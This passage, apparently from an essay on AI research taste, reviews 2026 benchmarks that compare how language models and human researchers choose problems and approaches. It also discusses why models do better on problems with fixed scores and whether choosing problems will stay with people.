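| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
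| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that models have more trouble turning research directions into concrete approaches than finding the directions a community works on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results fit this fairly well, at 18% of the human level on problems, 10% on approaches and 3% on plans, but Llama 4 Scout did slightly better on approaches than on problems. Both were far below the human level even on problems, so the models were close to people only when directions were defined as broadly as labels.

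One example involves models made of many specialist parts, called experts, that don't all fit in fast memory. A human team retrained the part that selects experts to favour those already loaded. An AI agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so that they could be loaded early. A second proposal from the AI model behind that agent matched the human team's approach.

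The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because each human paper could match any of at least 1,135 other papers but only 300 proposals. But when the researchers had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose only gradually and levelled off well below the human level.

### Is resembling people the same as choosing well?

Measuring an idea's resemblance to other work can't be quite the same as judging its quality, because a direction nobody has thought of will match nothing. Szegedy told Olah that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless, and such ideas would score badly on a test of resemblance. To address this problem, *IdeaTaste* asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026, without telling them which were which.

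Across models, matching more human ideas didn't consistently bring higher ratings from the reviewers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human papers' average of 49.5. These ratings are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but they make it hard to use resemblance to human ideas as a measure of research taste.

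Proposals that matched a human paper seem somewhat more promising than those that didn't. Reviewers rated their expected success at 54 out of 100, compared with 47 for proposals that matched none. The human papers averaged 71. *IdeaTaste* interprets the unmatched proposals' lower score as a sign that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

That may be true on average, but a published paper has an advantage over a proposal. Somebody has usually tried the paper's idea and found that it worked well enough to write up, while failures usually go unpublished. The proposals hadn't been filtered this way. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so their opinion of AI may have affected their scores. The average is also a poor guide to the quality of the best ideas. A company with a hundred strange proposals would be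 very happy if one of them led to something as useful as MLA, even if the other 99 were poor.

None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results may understate what the leading models can do.

### Designing tests and grading arguments

METR added tasks that depend on judgement to its tests in November 2026. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation is similar to choosing a problem, because the designer has to decide which ability matters and isn't being measured well.

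How poor that result is depends on how often METR's staff would accept people's proposals. If they accepted one in ten proposals from skilled outsiders, a model as good as those outsiders would still have a 12% chance of getting 20 rejections in a row. But a model as good as METR's own staff would surely have produced something they wanted to use.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used LMCA, a set of rated conceptual arguments, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. No experiment can settle such arguments, so experts' ratings have to serve as the correct answers, as in TASTE.

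METR found that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In an earlier evaluation in June (METR, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

A test from political science separates the choice of question from the design of the study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics, and graders compared these with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist James Snyder. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat him on design, but they mostly did not beat him on the importance of the question.

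This seems to contradict *IdeaTaste*, where models differed from people more on approaches than on general directions, but the two tests measure different things. A sound method that no human team used counts as a miss in *IdeaTaste* but as a success in Hall and Myers's test. Hall and Myers also used different models, the most capable ones, and showed them summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Political science has standard ways to judge whether a study can separate cause from coincidence, and a model can learn those from textbooks.

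The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether models lack a sense of what is important, or whether question quality in their field is too poorly defined for anyone to aim for.

### Why models do better on fixed problems

AI systems do much better when the problem is fixed. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half as much computing time as the experts, and in Chen and colleagues' contest, agents beat people's ideas on all seven safety problems. All of these tasks produced a score within hours.

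One explanation is that models have had little training in choosing research directions. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and a program can check mathematics or code within seconds. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

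The best evidence for this explanation is that models improved when researchers supplied the missing feedback. GPT-4.1 could predict the results of published experiments only after Wen and colleagues trained it on past outcomes. AI Research Brief's *700K Paper Pairs Distill Taste, Null Spaces Expose Blind Spots* (2026) describes a similar attempt to train taste from citations, using 700,000 pairs of papers. The resulting judge outperformed GPT-5.2. However, a model trained on citations learns what other researchers will cite, so it could become very good at recognising fashionable work.

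A few examples in a prompt don't have the same effect. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, several models improved but others didn't. The models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Poor measures could explain some of the gap too. If people barely agree on the answer, a model with excellent judgement will still get a mediocre score. Careful filtering reduces this problem in TASTE, and researchers still clearly beat the models there. Noise in the ratings also can't easily explain why METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models designed.

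It is also hard to show that ease of checking explains where agents excel. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. Its author tested several task properties that might explain the pattern and found little support for any of them, but attributes this mostly to limits of the method and data.

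A third possibility is that choosing problems is a different kind of task from solving them. Someone choosing a direction has no fixed score to show that they are wrong, so they also have to decide what would count as being wrong. Researchers inside a company also know things that are never published, including which ideas their colleagues have tried and dropped. *IdeaTaste* found that giving agents more information about their field barely helped, but that information was statistics about published topics rather than a record of failures.

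The evidence so far suggests a difference of degree. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in TasteVal, Opus 5.0 built its own tests and kept about half of its efficiency. It had to do part of what choosing a problem requires, and did that part worse than the rest, but far from hopelessly. Missing feedback explains this pattern more simply than a separate kind of ability would. If that explanation is right, people should also be bad at choosing problems, since they get little feedback too. The 53% agreement in TASTE is at least consistent with that.

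### Will problem choice stay with people?

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in research taste, which includes "choosing which problems matter", deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach. It compares this to a career in which new employees receive a specified task, more experienced ones receive a goal, and the most senior decide what the team should work on. By mid-2026, Claude could often work from a goal, as the more experienced employees do.

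On the first reading, models never acquire good taste and people keep choosing the problems. Anthropic argues that progress would still speed up, because each person could direct far more work. A short calculation shows how much, leaving aside the wait for chips. If setting directions is a share *h* of the work and agents do everything else *k* times as fast, the whole goes

1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

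times as fast. With *h* at 5% and *k* at 10, that is 6.9 times. However fast the agents become, it can't exceed 20 times, because people still need as long as before for their 5%. The limit would fall to 5 times if directing so many agents turned out to be 20% of the work.

On the second reading, taste is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles, and that they are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

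These examples support the second reading less than they seem to. Almost anyone can tell within seconds whether a model has explained a joke correctly, so that skill never had the feedback problem that problem choice has. The 76% figure comes from another copy of Claude judging whether a session succeeded, and a person chose each task, even if they described it vaguely. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can teach a model to choose problems. It considers a lasting stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, but that argument is weakest for problem choice, which nobody can measure well.

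The second reading still seems more likely to be right eventually, since these tests show no evidence of a barrier and Fable 5's results in TASTE may reflect early progress. The timing is much harder to predict because that requires a reliable measure of the trend, and 92 pairs of proposals are too few to distinguish slow improvement from none.

Companies could also keep people in charge of choosing problems for some time after models become good enough to do it. Anthropic gave its automated safety researchers problems that had an objective benchmark, partly because people can misjudge research that is hard to supervise and miss an AI system's errors. A badly chosen research direction is that kind of error, and a company might use a year of experiment compute before discovering it. But agents that finish projects in days need new ones every few days, and managers who can't keep up may let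 models choose before anyone has shown that they choose well.
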